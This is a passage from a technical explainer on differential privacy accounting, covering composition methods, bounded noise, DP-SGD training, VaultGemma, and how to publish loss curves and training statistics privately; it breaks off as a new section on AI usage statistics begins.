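A true count of 412 could come out anywhere from −901 to 1,725. Plain Laplace noise at that scale already gives the whole table a pure guarantee with epsilon 1, so the company would be using up its delta to limit the noise to a range too wide to be useful. Gaussian noise does even worse. Balle and Wang's exact condition, applied to one count with these small shares of epsilon and delta, gives the standard deviation of 410.

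Basic composition works for any mixture of mechanisms, needs only the epsilon and delta of each, and still holds if the company picks a statistic after seeing the noisy results of earlier ones. But it assumes that every count's loss reaches its limit in the same direction. With Laplace noise of scale 100, each count's loss is almost always either +0.01 or −0.01, with nearly equal chances. A total of 1 requires +0.01 from all 100 counts, which happens about once in 10³⁰ tables. Normally the losses mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a delta of one in a million, the real epsilon of this table is about 0.39.

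### Rényi accounting

To take advantage of this cancelling, a publisher needs to describe each loss by more than its limit. Rényi accounting uses the Rényi divergence, the same average that showed redrawn Gaussian noise to be safe. In terms of the privacy loss L, its value at order α is

D_α = (1/(α−1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)L)].

When the noise in two releases is independent, the average of e^((α−1)(L₁+L₂)) is the product of the two separate averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergences of any number of releases simply add up, order by order. The total then has to become an epsilon and a delta. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives

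δ ≤ e^((α−1)(D_α − ε)), for every α above 1,

and the publisher uses whichever order gives the smallest delta.

For the table, each Gaussian count contributes α/(2σ²), so the total D_α is 100α/(2σ²). The best order α is about 29, and the noise needs a standard deviation of about 54. Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 as the *moments accountant*, for training models with differential privacy. It suits training because a run has thousands of steps and each adds one term to a sum.

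An average doesn't determine the exact chance of a large loss, so the last step loses some precision. A sharper conversion formula lowers the standard deviation to about 45, still above the 42 required with Gaussian noise.

### Keeping the whole distribution of the loss

A privacy-loss-distribution accountant keeps the probability of every possible loss. Whole-number Laplace noise makes a small example, because it allows only two losses. Say the debt count has epsilon 1, the true count is 412 and the neighbouring dataset has 411. Any published figure of 412 or more has a loss of +1, and any lower figure has a loss of −1. The probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the company publishes the count twice with fresh noise, the losses combine as follows:

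| Total loss | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Both losses are +1 | 53.4% |
| 0 | One of each | 39.3% |
| −2 | Both losses are −1 | 7.2% |

Mathematicians call this way of combining two distributions a convolution. The exact delta for any epsilon then comes from the losses above epsilon:

δ(ε) = Σ Pr[L] · (1 − e^(ε−L)), summed over all L greater than ε.

With two releases, the sum is empty at epsilon 2, so delta is 0. At epsilon 1.9, delta is already 5%, so two releases allow no meaningful reduction in epsilon. With 100 releases, the highest totals are so rare that epsilon can fall a long way before delta reaches one in a million. The publisher repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and takes the larger delta.

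Continuous noise has infinitely many possible losses, so a program first sorts them into narrow buckets. Sommer and colleagues describe one such tool, PrivacyBuckets, and note that Google's open-source library uses the same approach. The program rounds every loss up, so the computed delta can be slightly too high but never too low. It can handle thousands of releases by using the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for fast convolution.

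Gaussian noise doesn't require a program, because a sum of normally distributed losses is also normal. 100 counts therefore behave exactly like one count with sensitivity √100 = 10, and each needs noise with a standard deviation of 42, ten times the 4.2 for the debt count. If the company publishes such a table every month for a year, with the same users in every count, the total epsilon is about 3.9 at a delta of one in a million. Basic composition would give an epsilon of 12 and a delta twelve times as large.

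Plain Laplace noise needs a scale of about 41.5 for the table, or a standard deviation of 59.

These figures depend on knowing the shape of the noise. If someone has recorded only an epsilon and a delta for each count, the company has to assume the worst losses that fit them, which are plus or minus epsilon, and infinity with probability delta. This makes almost no difference for Laplace noise, whose losses already follow nearly that pattern, but for Gaussian noise it would raise the standard deviation from 42 to about 190. A publisher should therefore record the type and scale of the noise and the sensitivity of each statistic, as well as its epsilon and delta.

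### Accountants from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on data that enters only some of the releases. Suppose a company publishes a statistic every day for a month but uses each user's data on only one randomly chosen day. An observer who doesn't know the day learns less about that user, but the privacy gain is hard to calculate. The observer has to average over the days when the user's data might have been used, so the program has to add likelihood ratios (the exponentials of the losses) instead of the losses that ordinary composition adds. These ratios range from tiny to enormous, and if the buckets are narrow enough for the small ones, covering the large ones takes far too many.

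Two analyses from 2025 bounded the Rényi divergence for this scheme, and an accountant from early 2026 computes the whole loss distribution. That accountant is slow at high accuracy, typically taking over an hour for one training method with thousands of inner steps and more than ten thousand updates. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, solve this by doubling the bucket width each time the ratio doubles and running a separate Fourier transform for each range. They also split each value's probability between the two neighbouring grid points, which preserves its average, instead of rounding every value up.

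In their example from that training method, the main calculation takes 0.012 seconds and lowers the proven epsilon from 0.985 to 0.92 at a delta of one in a million. The noise and the actual privacy of the release are unchanged, and only the upper bound on the privacy loss is tighter. An epsilon from an older accountant may therefore overstate the privacy loss, and two published epsilons are comparable only if they were computed with similarly tight accounting.

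Other accounting methods are designed for particular releases. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) covers the 2020 US census, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* covers artificial records that imitate a private dataset.

### What an infinite loss does to the total

The distinguishing events of truncated noise have an infinite loss, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite at every order. A loss-distribution accountant can still handle them, because it has a separate bucket for infinity. Adding any finite loss to an infinite one leaves it infinite, so the total is finite only if every release has a finite loss. If release i has an infinite loss with probability δᵢ, the probability of an infinite total is

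δ_∞ = 1 − ∏(1 − δᵢ).

The same sum gives the 79% chance that an observer rules out a count of 411 after ten releases with uniform noise. The delta for the whole table is δ_∞ plus the contribution from the finite losses above epsilon, and raising epsilon shrinks only that contribution.

The company therefore has to decide how much of its delta to allocate to infinite losses. Basic composition gave each truncated Laplace count a delta of one in 100 million. Across 100 counts, δ_∞ uses all but about five parts in ten trillion of the one-in-a-million allowance. At a delta of one in a million, this table has an epsilon of about 0.63, compared with 0.39 for plain Laplace noise of the same scale, so the hard limit removes much of the benefit of careful accounting.

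The company can add less noise by reserving half of delta for the finite losses. Each count then has an infinite loss with probability five in a billion. The scale of the noise falls from 100 to 43, its standard deviation from 141 to 61, and its limit from ±1,313 to about ±630. The company can also use Gaussian noise cut off in the same way, which has a standard deviation of 44 and a limit of ±234.

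| Noise on each of the 100 counts | How the company adds up the losses | Standard deviation | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Basic composition | 410 | None |
| Truncated Laplace | Basic composition | 141 | ±1,313 |
| Truncated Laplace | Loss distribution | 61 | ±630 |
| Plain Laplace | Loss distribution | 59 | None |
| Gaussian | Rényi, with Markov's inequality | 54 | None |
| Truncated Gaussian | Loss distribution | 44 | ±234 |
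| Gaussian | Loss distribution | 42 | None |

Rényi accounting can also handle truncated noise if the publisher sets the infinite losses aside first. Sommer and colleagues write ω for their total probability and use

δ = ω + (1 − ω) · e^((α−1)(D_α − ε)),

with D_α calculated from the remaining results. Two details make the proof harder than the formula suggests. The pair of datasets with the largest ω may not be the pair with the largest divergence, and leaving out the impossible results rescales the two distributions by different amounts. They get round both by requiring a single pair that is worst in both respects, which simple counts have.

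*Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) takes the same approach for tables of counts with truncated Gaussian noise. If one user can change k counts, the divergence of order α is at most α·k/(2σ²), the same bound as for ordinary Gaussian noise, and delta accounts for the results beyond the cut-off.

### Why Gaussian noise does better in large tables

Careful accounting narrows the gap between Laplace and Gaussian noise but does not close it. Laplace noise still needs a standard deviation of 59, compared with 42 for Gaussian noise. For a single count, however, Gaussian noise needed a standard deviation nearly three times that of Laplace noise. Dong, Su and Zhang explain both results in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021).

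An attacker who sees the published result has to decide which of two neighbouring datasets, D or D′, produced it. The attacker can mistake D for D′ or D′ for D, and has to trade one error off against the other. A given epsilon and delta set a minimum for these errors. For a single statistic, truncated Laplace noise keeps the attacker's errors close to that minimum along the whole trade-off. Gaussian noise keeps them well above it in places, so it hides more than the guarantee requires, which takes extra noise.

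As the number of statistics grows, the attacker's trade-off approaches the Gaussian one for a large family of noise distributions. In the numerical examples, the two are already very close with 30 statistics. The remaining task is to find the noise shape that reaches this trade-off with the least variance.

When a user shifts a count by 1, the privacy loss on that count is roughly the slope of the logarithm of the noise density. Over many counts, the total loss approaches a normal distribution whose spread depends only on the average squared slope, known as the Fisher information. For Laplace noise of scale b, the slope is always 1/b in size, so the Fisher information is 1/b². For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ². The two give the same privacy when b equals σ, but the Laplace noise then has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. No other noise distribution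 can give the same privacy with less variance than the Gaussian, because by the Cramér–Rao inequality the variance times the Fisher information is at least 1, and for Gaussian noise it is exactly 1.

Dong and colleagues warn that their limit is not itself a privacy guarantee, because it leaves out a small fraction of the ways in which neighbouring datasets can differ. For example, if a user's data changes only one statistic, the others don't affect that user's privacy and the loss doesn't average out. A publisher can use the theorem to choose the shape of the noise, but needs a privacy accountant to calculate epsilon. The proof doesn't establish the result for bounded noise, and they name that extension as future work.

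### Noise that fades out before its limit

Some uses need a firm limit on every error in a large table, and cutting off a Laplace or Gaussian curve isn't the only way to get one. In *A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Yuval Dagan and Gil Kur draw the noise from an interval between −R and R with density proportional to

exp( −1/(1 − x²)² ), where x is the noise divided by R.

The density is highest in the middle and falls smoothly to zero at both ends, and there is almost no probability near the limits. With R = 100, the density one unit inside the limit is proportional to e^(−2,525), so infinite losses use up almost none of delta. The density of truncated Laplace noise drops abruptly to zero at its limits, so the ends of its range always hold some probability, and each new statistic adds more to δ_∞.

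The density must not fall too fast either. The loss on each count is roughly the slope of the exponent divided by R, and the slope becomes very large near the ends. A result there would be possible under both datasets but would still strongly indicate which one was used. Dagan and Kur therefore require that the noise rarely land where the slope is steep. With this density, the probability of a slope of at least t is at most a constant times e^(−(t/4)^(2/3)). This tail is so heavy that the usual averages are infinite, so their proof treats the few very steep results separately and shows that the remaining losses add up almost like Gaussian losses.

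For k statistics of sensitivity Δ, the resulting limit is

R = C · Δ · √(k · ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where C depends only on the shape of the density. Every error stays below R with certainty, and the guarantee holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. An earlier lower bound by Steinke and Ullman shows that, up to the constant, no private method can have a smaller largest error. With Gaussian noise the likely largest error has an additional factor of √(ln k), because the more draws a table contains, the further out the most extreme one lies. In 95% of tables, the largest of 1,000 Gaussian errors is below 4.05 standard deviations, and the largest of a million is below 5.45.

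Dagan and Kur compared bounded and Gaussian noise numerically at an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, using Balle and Wang's exact calibration for the Gaussian. With 1,000 statistics, the 95th percentile of a table's largest error was the same for both. With a million, it was 29% lower for the bounded noise, whose maximum possible error was also 28% lower than the 99.9th percentile for the Gaussian. The comparison slightly favors the Gaussian, because its calculation was exact while the one for bounded noise was an upper bound.

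Bounded noise improves on Gaussian noise only in the largest error. Dagan and Kur do not compare variances, but the Fisher information of their density gives a comparison for large tables. At equal privacy, the standard deviation of the bounded noise is about 22% larger than the Gaussian's, so its variance is about 49% larger. Gaussian noise is therefore better for readers who add up or average many counts, or look at one typical count. Bounded noise is useful when a single very wrong figure among thousands would do harm.

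Dagan and Kur prove that if the noise on each statistic is independent, bounded and has a single peak, its bound must be at least on the order of ln(1/δ) · ln k. Privacy restricts how fast the noise's density can fall, and the density must become tiny before it can drop to zero, so the noise needs a minimum range. When δ is so small that ln(1/δ) exceeds roughly k/(ln k)², this minimum is greater than √(k · ln(1/δ)), and no such noise can match the best known methods. Dagan and Kur believe that the single-peak assumption is unnecessary.

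For a million statistics, the threshold is a delta of around e^(−5,200), far below anything a publisher would choose. In 2020, Ghazi and colleagues found a method that works for smaller deltas by shuffling the questions and correcting the worst answers in several stages.

### Clamping and resampling in the account

Clamping the counts after adding noise does not change the privacy cost. If the company replaces the negative counts in its table with 0, the accountant still calculates epsilon from only the sensitivity, the type and scale of the noise, and the number of counts, so the result is the same. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* relies on the same property to drop low noisy counts without further privacy loss.

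With Laplace noise, redrawing negative counts raises the epsilon of every count, and these increases add up like any other privacy loss. If the company redrew the negative counts in the table, a noise scale of about 83 would be enough to keep the total guarantee, compared with 41.5 without redraws. With Gaussian noise, results from Fu and colleagues allow the company to enter a redrawn count at its ordinary Rényi divergence.

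### An epsilon for one particular dataset

The worst-case guarantee has to cover every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. Hu and colleagues calculate a data-specific epsilon, known as *per-instance* differential privacy, which compares only the company's real dataset with its neighbours. For ordinary Gaussian noise and a fixed sensitivity, the two give the same epsilon, because the noise has the same distribution around every true value. With a fixed range, the data-specific epsilon also depends on the true value.

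Hu and colleagues give a formula for the Fisher information that a clamped or resampled Gaussian result carries about the true value. For clamping it gives the following, as a share of what an unclamped result would carry:

| Position of the true value | Information left after clamping |
|---|---|
| Middle of a range that extends 3 standard deviations each way | 99.98% |
| Exactly at one end of that range | 82% |
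| One standard deviation beyond the end | 47% |

When the true value lies far outside the range, nearly every clamped result equals the endpoint, and an observer learns hardly anything from it. This doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, which must also cover datasets whose true value is in the middle of the range. For example, the true value of a debt count clamped at 0 may be 0 or 412. At 412 the clamp almost never changes the result, so the worst-case epsilon is the same as without clamping. A very narrow range reduces the privacy loss slightly even when the true value is in the middle. Clamping at one standard deviation either side of the centre leaves 94% of the information, but few published statistics would still be useful if clamped that tightly. Truncating the noise around the true value doesn't reduce the privacy loss, because the range moves with the data.

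Bounding can reduce privacy loss more in model training. At each step, a program calculates how every example would change the model's parameters, limits each example's influence, adds up the changes and adds noise. Training often still works if the program then clamps the noisy total for each parameter. Hu and colleagues tested this on the labelled image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a collection of pet photographs. They took large image models already trained on public images and trained only a final linear layer on top. For each target accuracy, they searched for the settings with the lowest epsilon, with and without bounding.

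On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, bounding reduced the per-instance epsilon by as much as 30% at equal accuracy. The reduction varied considerably with the model and the accuracy target. For one large model with a target of 80% accuracy, the reduction from clamping was a little over 12%.

The experiments differ from standard private training in two ways that limit what they show. The program used all the training data at every step instead of the random batches used in most private training, because the usual formulas for random batches depend on the symmetry of unbounded Gaussian noise. Both versions also limited each example's influence on every parameter separately. Standard training limits the overall length of the change, which suits Gaussian noise better, so the saving over standard training may be smaller.

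Because the per-instance epsilon depends on the private data, publishing it can reveal that data. Suppose the company adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4.2 to a count, clamps the result at 0, and publishes how much information the clamp removed. The figure is 18% if the true count is 0 and 13% if it is 1. Anyone who repeats the calculation can work out the true count, so the noise on the published count no longer protects anyone. Hu and colleagues describe releasing such figures as an active area of research. Until a company has a private method for releasing its per-instance epsilon, it should keep that number internal and publish the worst-case one.

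## Publishing statistics about a training run

A company can easily calculate how much one person can change a count of its users. Statistics about training an AI model are harder to protect because one person's text can change the model itself. Developers publish statistics such as loss curves (which show how well a model predicts text as training goes on), batch sizes, step counts, the size and mixture of the training data, and the websites the data came from.

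### What developers have published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 37% scores 1.0, and one that gives it 47% scores 0.76. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year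 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The held-out text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so it could expose mainly the company's programmers.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The Commission chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mixture, but they must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content (small companies list fewer), and answer two yes-or-no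 questions about whether they trained on their users' data. The template doesn't require noise or a formal privacy guarantee for any field.

Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began in August, and OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in September. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". In the field for domain names, it listed kinds of source, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but named no sites. OpenAI says it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings, and that it filters the data to reduce personal information. Filtering removes the personal details that the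 filter recognises, but does not limit what remains.

Google gave a formal privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in ten billion, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit.

### Dataset sizes and domain names

Differential privacy barely reduces the accuracy of published figures for the size or mixture of a large dataset. Suppose 100 billion tokens of a training set come from chats, and the company caps each user's contribution at a million. At epsilon 1, the company would add Laplace noise with a scale of a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. The noise hides any one user's contribution, but a competitor can still see roughly how much chat data the company used, which the Commission's broad ranges hide.

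If the privacy unit is everything on one person's website, differential privacy allows the company to name that site with a probability of at most delta. But the Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so a site's owner is supposed to be able to find the site on the list. No publisher can both meet that aim and give the site this protection. A company could still protect the people who post on a large forum by capping each person's posts and adding noise to each site's size before ranking the sites. Nobody could then tell from the list whether one person's comments had put the forum in the top 10%.

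### Training with differential privacy

A developer who wants to protect the training data might think of adding noise to the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this fails. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can change the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence at every step of training instead:

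1. The program draws a random batch, in which each example takes part with probability q.
2. For each example in the batch it computes the gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how to change every weight to reduce the loss on that example.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 30 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
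4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It updates the weights with the result.
6. After the last step, a privacy accountant computes epsilon and delta from q, σ and the number of steps.

Clipping limits how much each example's gradient can contribute, so each sum has sensitivity C. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually after averaging, which doesn't limit any single example's contribution. Because the noise grows with C, the guarantee depends only on σ, the *noise multiplier*. Updating the weights is post-processing, so the guarantee covers every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one.

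Much of VaultGemma's privacy protection comes from drawing its training batches at random. Sinha and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence was used in about four steps. If an observer knew one of those steps, the noise in that step alone would give an epsilon of about 11. The whole run has an epsilon of 2 because the observer doesn't know which steps used the sequence.

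The choice of accountant also affects the epsilon. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, with q at 1%, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of one in 100,000, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 1.26. The best general composition theorem before it gave 9.34.

### How much VaultGemma's guarantee covers

The privacy unit is a sequence, which is not a person and not always a document. Google's program packed short documents together, split long ones, and could sample the same document up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units, and that the program sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. For a short document that ended up in seven sequences, the group formula gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 in 100,000. Someone whose name appears on many web pages has even less protection.

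VaultGemma's delta is slightly larger than one over the number of training sequences, although *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, repeats the usual advice to keep it far below that. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss rarely exceeds epsilon by much, so the large delta matters less here than it would with truncated noise.

On average, the noise protects a sequence much better than epsilon 2 suggests. Epsilon 2 alone would allow an attacker who starts at 50% to guess correctly up to 88% of the time whether a certain sequence was in the data. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, prove a tighter limit for runs that use every record once per pass over the data, at a random step. With M steps per pass and E passes, the attacker's accuracy is at most

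1/2 + (1/4) · √( (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1 ).

VaultGemma drew its batches slightly differently, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. For a run with the same noise multiplier, 24,500 steps per pass and four passes, the formula gives a limit of 51.2%. That is an average over many runs, and in a rare run the attacker could be far more certain.

### By-products of private training

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the noisy sums and anything computed from them alone, but not other figures calculated from the raw data during training, such as the loss on each batch or the share of gradients clipped. Developers routinely log such figures and may publish charts of them.

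If only one record in the dataset ever has a gradient longer than C, an observer who knows this learns that the record was in the data as soon as the chart of the clipped share rises above zero. In a run like VaultGemma's, the record has about a 98% chance of being used in at least one step. The example is extreme, but a guarantee that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets has to cover it.

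The company can publish a noisy share at almost no cost. One record changes the number of clipped gradients in a step by at most 1, so the company adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to that number. The number and the gradient sum then behave like one Gaussian release, and together they cost as much as a gradient sum with noise multiplier σ′, where

1/σ′² = 1/σ² + 1/s².

With VaultGemma's batches and s = 100, the published share would have an error of about 0.02 percentage points. Keeping epsilon at 2 would require 0.002% more gradient noise. Even with a batch of 250 and a noise multiplier of 1, publishing a share accurate to about five percentage points requires only 0.3% more gradient noise.

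The batch loss can be published the same way. If the program caps each example's loss at 10, adding noise with standard deviation 1,000 to the total loss of VaultGemma's batch increases the privacy loss by another 0.002% and gives an average accurate to about 0.002 at every step.

The noisy share also makes *adaptive clipping* possible. A C that is too low distorts the gradients, and one that is too high adds needless noise, but the right value depends on the data and changes during training. Galen Andrew and colleagues proposed in 2019 that C follow a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median. After each step, the program lowers C by a small factor if the noisy share of unclipped gradients is above one half, and raises it if the share is below. The adjustment is post-processing, so adaptive clipping adds only the privacy loss from the noisy share. Clamping the noisy sums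 as well, as Hu and colleagues did, doesn't lower the worst-case epsilon.

The batch size is a less obvious by-product, which varies with random sampling and depends on the data. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) distinguishes the original algorithm, which divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, from a newer variant that divides by the actual one. In the newer variant, an extra example changes the divisor as well as the sum. If its gradient points the opposite way from all the others, the average can move almost twice as far as a sensitivity of C allows, so an accountant that assumes this sensitivity underestimates epsilon.

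### Settings chosen by looking at results

The usual accounting also assumes that the developer fixed the settings without looking at the data. Ertan and van Dijk list these settings as the number of steps, the noise multiplier, C, the learning-rate schedule (how large each update is) and a public upper limit on the number of records. In practice, developers train many times and keep the best run. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) examines whether that choice reveals private information.

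Publishing the best of several training runs can reveal more about a record than a single run could, even if every run is private. Suppose each run has epsilon 1, and the chance of an unusually high score is 10% without a certain record and 27% with it. A company trains ten times and publishes the best model. The chance that no run scores that high is 35% without the record and 4% with it. If the published model has an ordinary score, the odds that the record was absent rise by a factor of 8.3, three times the limit for a single run.

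The remedy is to make the number of runs random and keep it secret. If the company stops after each run with probability 1/10, it still trains ten times on average, but now an ordinary best score may just mean that it stopped early. The two chances become 47% and 21%, a factor of 2.2. In general, let γ be the probability of stopping after each run, p the probability that one run produces a model x, and H the probability that one run scores higher than x. Leaving ties aside,

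Pr[the company publishes x] = γ·p / ( (γ + (1−γ)·H) · (γ + (1−γ)·(H + p)) ).

Between neighbouring datasets, p, H and H + p can each change by at most a factor of e^ε, so the expression changes by at most a factor of e^(3ε). Tuning therefore has a privacy guarantee of 3ε, whatever the average number of runs, whereas basic composition gives 10ε for ten runs. Each run's ε must cover both the model and its score.

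This proof applies only to runs with a pure guarantee, which DP-SGD can't give, so Papernot and Steinke extend the idea using the Rényi divergence. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, point out that such methods still raise epsilon considerably and need a full training run for every candidate. They tune on a random subset of the private data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset, which reduces both the increase in epsilon and the amount of computation. A developer with suitable public data can tune on that without using any epsilon.

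Sinha and colleagues chose VaultGemma's settings by experiment. For each model size and noise level, they trained with seven learning rates and fitted a curve to find the best one, and they tried five training lengths. They do not state the privacy loss from these runs. If the runs used the private data, the stated epsilon of 2 does not account for them. The practical leak is probably tiny, since the experiments yielded only a few settings and each sequence was one of billions. VaultGemma's tokenizer, the list of 256,000 word pieces into which it divides text, also has no privacy guarantee.

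### A loss curve on held-out documents

Suppose the chatbot company trains its own model and wants to publish its loss at 1,000 checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. It measures the loss on 100,000 documents kept out of training, caps each document's loss at 10, and treats the number of documents as public.

1. Replacing one document changes the average at one checkpoint by at most 10/100,000 = 0.0001.
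2. The same document counts at all 1,000 checkpoints, so it can move the whole curve by a straight-line distance of √1,000 · 0.0001 = 0.0032.
3. Gaussian noise for epsilon 1 and a delta of one in a million needs 4.2 times that distance, which is a standard deviation of 0.013 at every checkpoint.

The classical Gaussian formula would give 0.017. Laplace noise with epsilon split equally among the checkpoints would need a scale of 0.1.

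Noise with a standard deviation of 0.013 is barely visible on a curve that falls from 10 to 1, but it matters more for OpenAI's figures. The difference between two noisy points has a standard deviation of 0.019, so a year of progress at the earlier pace of 0.022 would be hard to see, while a year at 0.156 would be obvious. Smoothing the noisy curve doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and averaging ten neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise to 0.004.

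OpenAI published 13 figures instead of 1,000, which would need less noise, but its held-out set may need more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. With the same cap, the noise depends on the number of documents as follows:

| Held-out documents | Noise on each of 13 figures | Noise on each of 1,000 figures |
|---|---|---|
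| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.3 |

With 1,000 documents, the noise on 13 figures would be as large as the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The company would have to lower the cap. Lowering it from 10 to 2 would cut the noise to a fifth, but would make the average too low if some documents are hard to predict.

Clamping the noisy averages to the range from 0 to 10 changes almost nothing, except at the start of training. A loss of 1 is 75 standard deviations above zero, so clamping doesn't cause the bias seen in tables of small counts. But an untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 256,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.5. Every document's loss is then capped at 10, so the true average of the capped losses is exactly 10, and clamping lowers about half of the noisy averages. The company can avoid this by starting the chart a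 little later.

This guarantee holds only if the held-out documents, and any copies of them, stay out of training. The team also can't use their exact loss to decide when to stop or which settings to keep, because the model would then depend on them. Decisions based on the noisy curve don't weaken the guarantee. If one author wrote 20 of the documents, protecting the author takes 20 times the noise. Epsilon 1 covers only the held-out documents. The curve also depends on the training data, and the calculation doesn't limit what the curve reveals about that data.

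### Loss on the training data

Now suppose the company publishes the average loss on 100,000 training documents instead. The formula looks the same, and it is tempting to use 0.0001 again. But removing a document x from training also changes the weights, from θ to θ′, and with them the loss ℓ on every other document:

f(D) − f(D′) = (1/N) · ℓ(θ, x) + (1/N) · Σ [ℓ(θ, xᵢ) − ℓ(θ′, xᵢ)].

The first term is at most 10/N, or 0.0001 as before. The second is an average of N small changes, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The only limit the company can prove for it is 10, the cap on the loss. With a sensitivity of 10, the noise would have to be about 1,300, on a quantity that lies between 0 and 10.

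In most runs, one document probably changes the published statistic by far less than 0.0001. But differential privacy needs a limit that holds for every dataset, and nobody has a useful one for large neural networks. A single example with a huge gradient can destabilize an ordinary run and raise the loss on everything else. The company also can't measure the effect and use that as the sensitivity, because it would have to retrain without each document in turn, and the measurement would itself depend on the private data.

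If the company trained with DP-SGD, the weights are already a private result, and composition allows later queries to depend on them. So the company can treat each checkpoint as fixed and consider only how one document changes that model's average loss. The second term disappears, and the sensitivity is 10/N again. By basic composition, the total epsilon and delta are those of training plus those of the loss curve.

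For a dataset of VaultGemma's size, noise of 0.0000014 would be enough to publish the training loss at 1,000 checkpoints with an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of one in 100 billion. The total epsilon would rise from 2 to 2.1. Calculating those losses would require running the model over 13 trillion tokens 1,000 times, so in practice the company would publish the noisy batch losses described above. Those also add little to epsilon, because each one is calculated from weights that are already private.

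A company that trained without noise can publish either a held-out curve with a privacy guarantee for the held-out documents or a training curve with no privacy guarantee.

### When the weights are public

Suppose a company trains a model without noise, publishes its loss curve with epsilon 1 and then releases the weights. The epsilon is correct for the curve, but the two releases together have no finite epsilon for anyone in the training data. An attacker would query the model instead of using the curve.

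Sinha and colleagues tested how well that works. They took about a million samples of training text, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy reproduced a detectable share of the text exactly or almost exactly, while VaultGemma reproduced none. The researchers also warn against applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a trained model, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the original data.

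Keeping the weights secret reduces the risk but does not remove it. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends differential privacy above all for final weights and for the model's predictions, because outsiders see these in normal use. Access controls can provide most of the protection for gradients and unfinished models, which stay inside the company.

Protecting the weights sacrifices far more usefulness than protecting the statistics. In a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma, whose weights are protected, answered 11% of the questions correctly, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. A developer who leaves the weights unprotected can still protect held-out documents by publishing a differentially private loss curve. That protection lasts even after the company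 releases the model, because those documents never influenced the weights.

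## Judging published statistics about how people use AI

A loss curve summarises documents, but usage statistics summarise what people typed into a chatbot in private. Companies protect these statistics in very different ways. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

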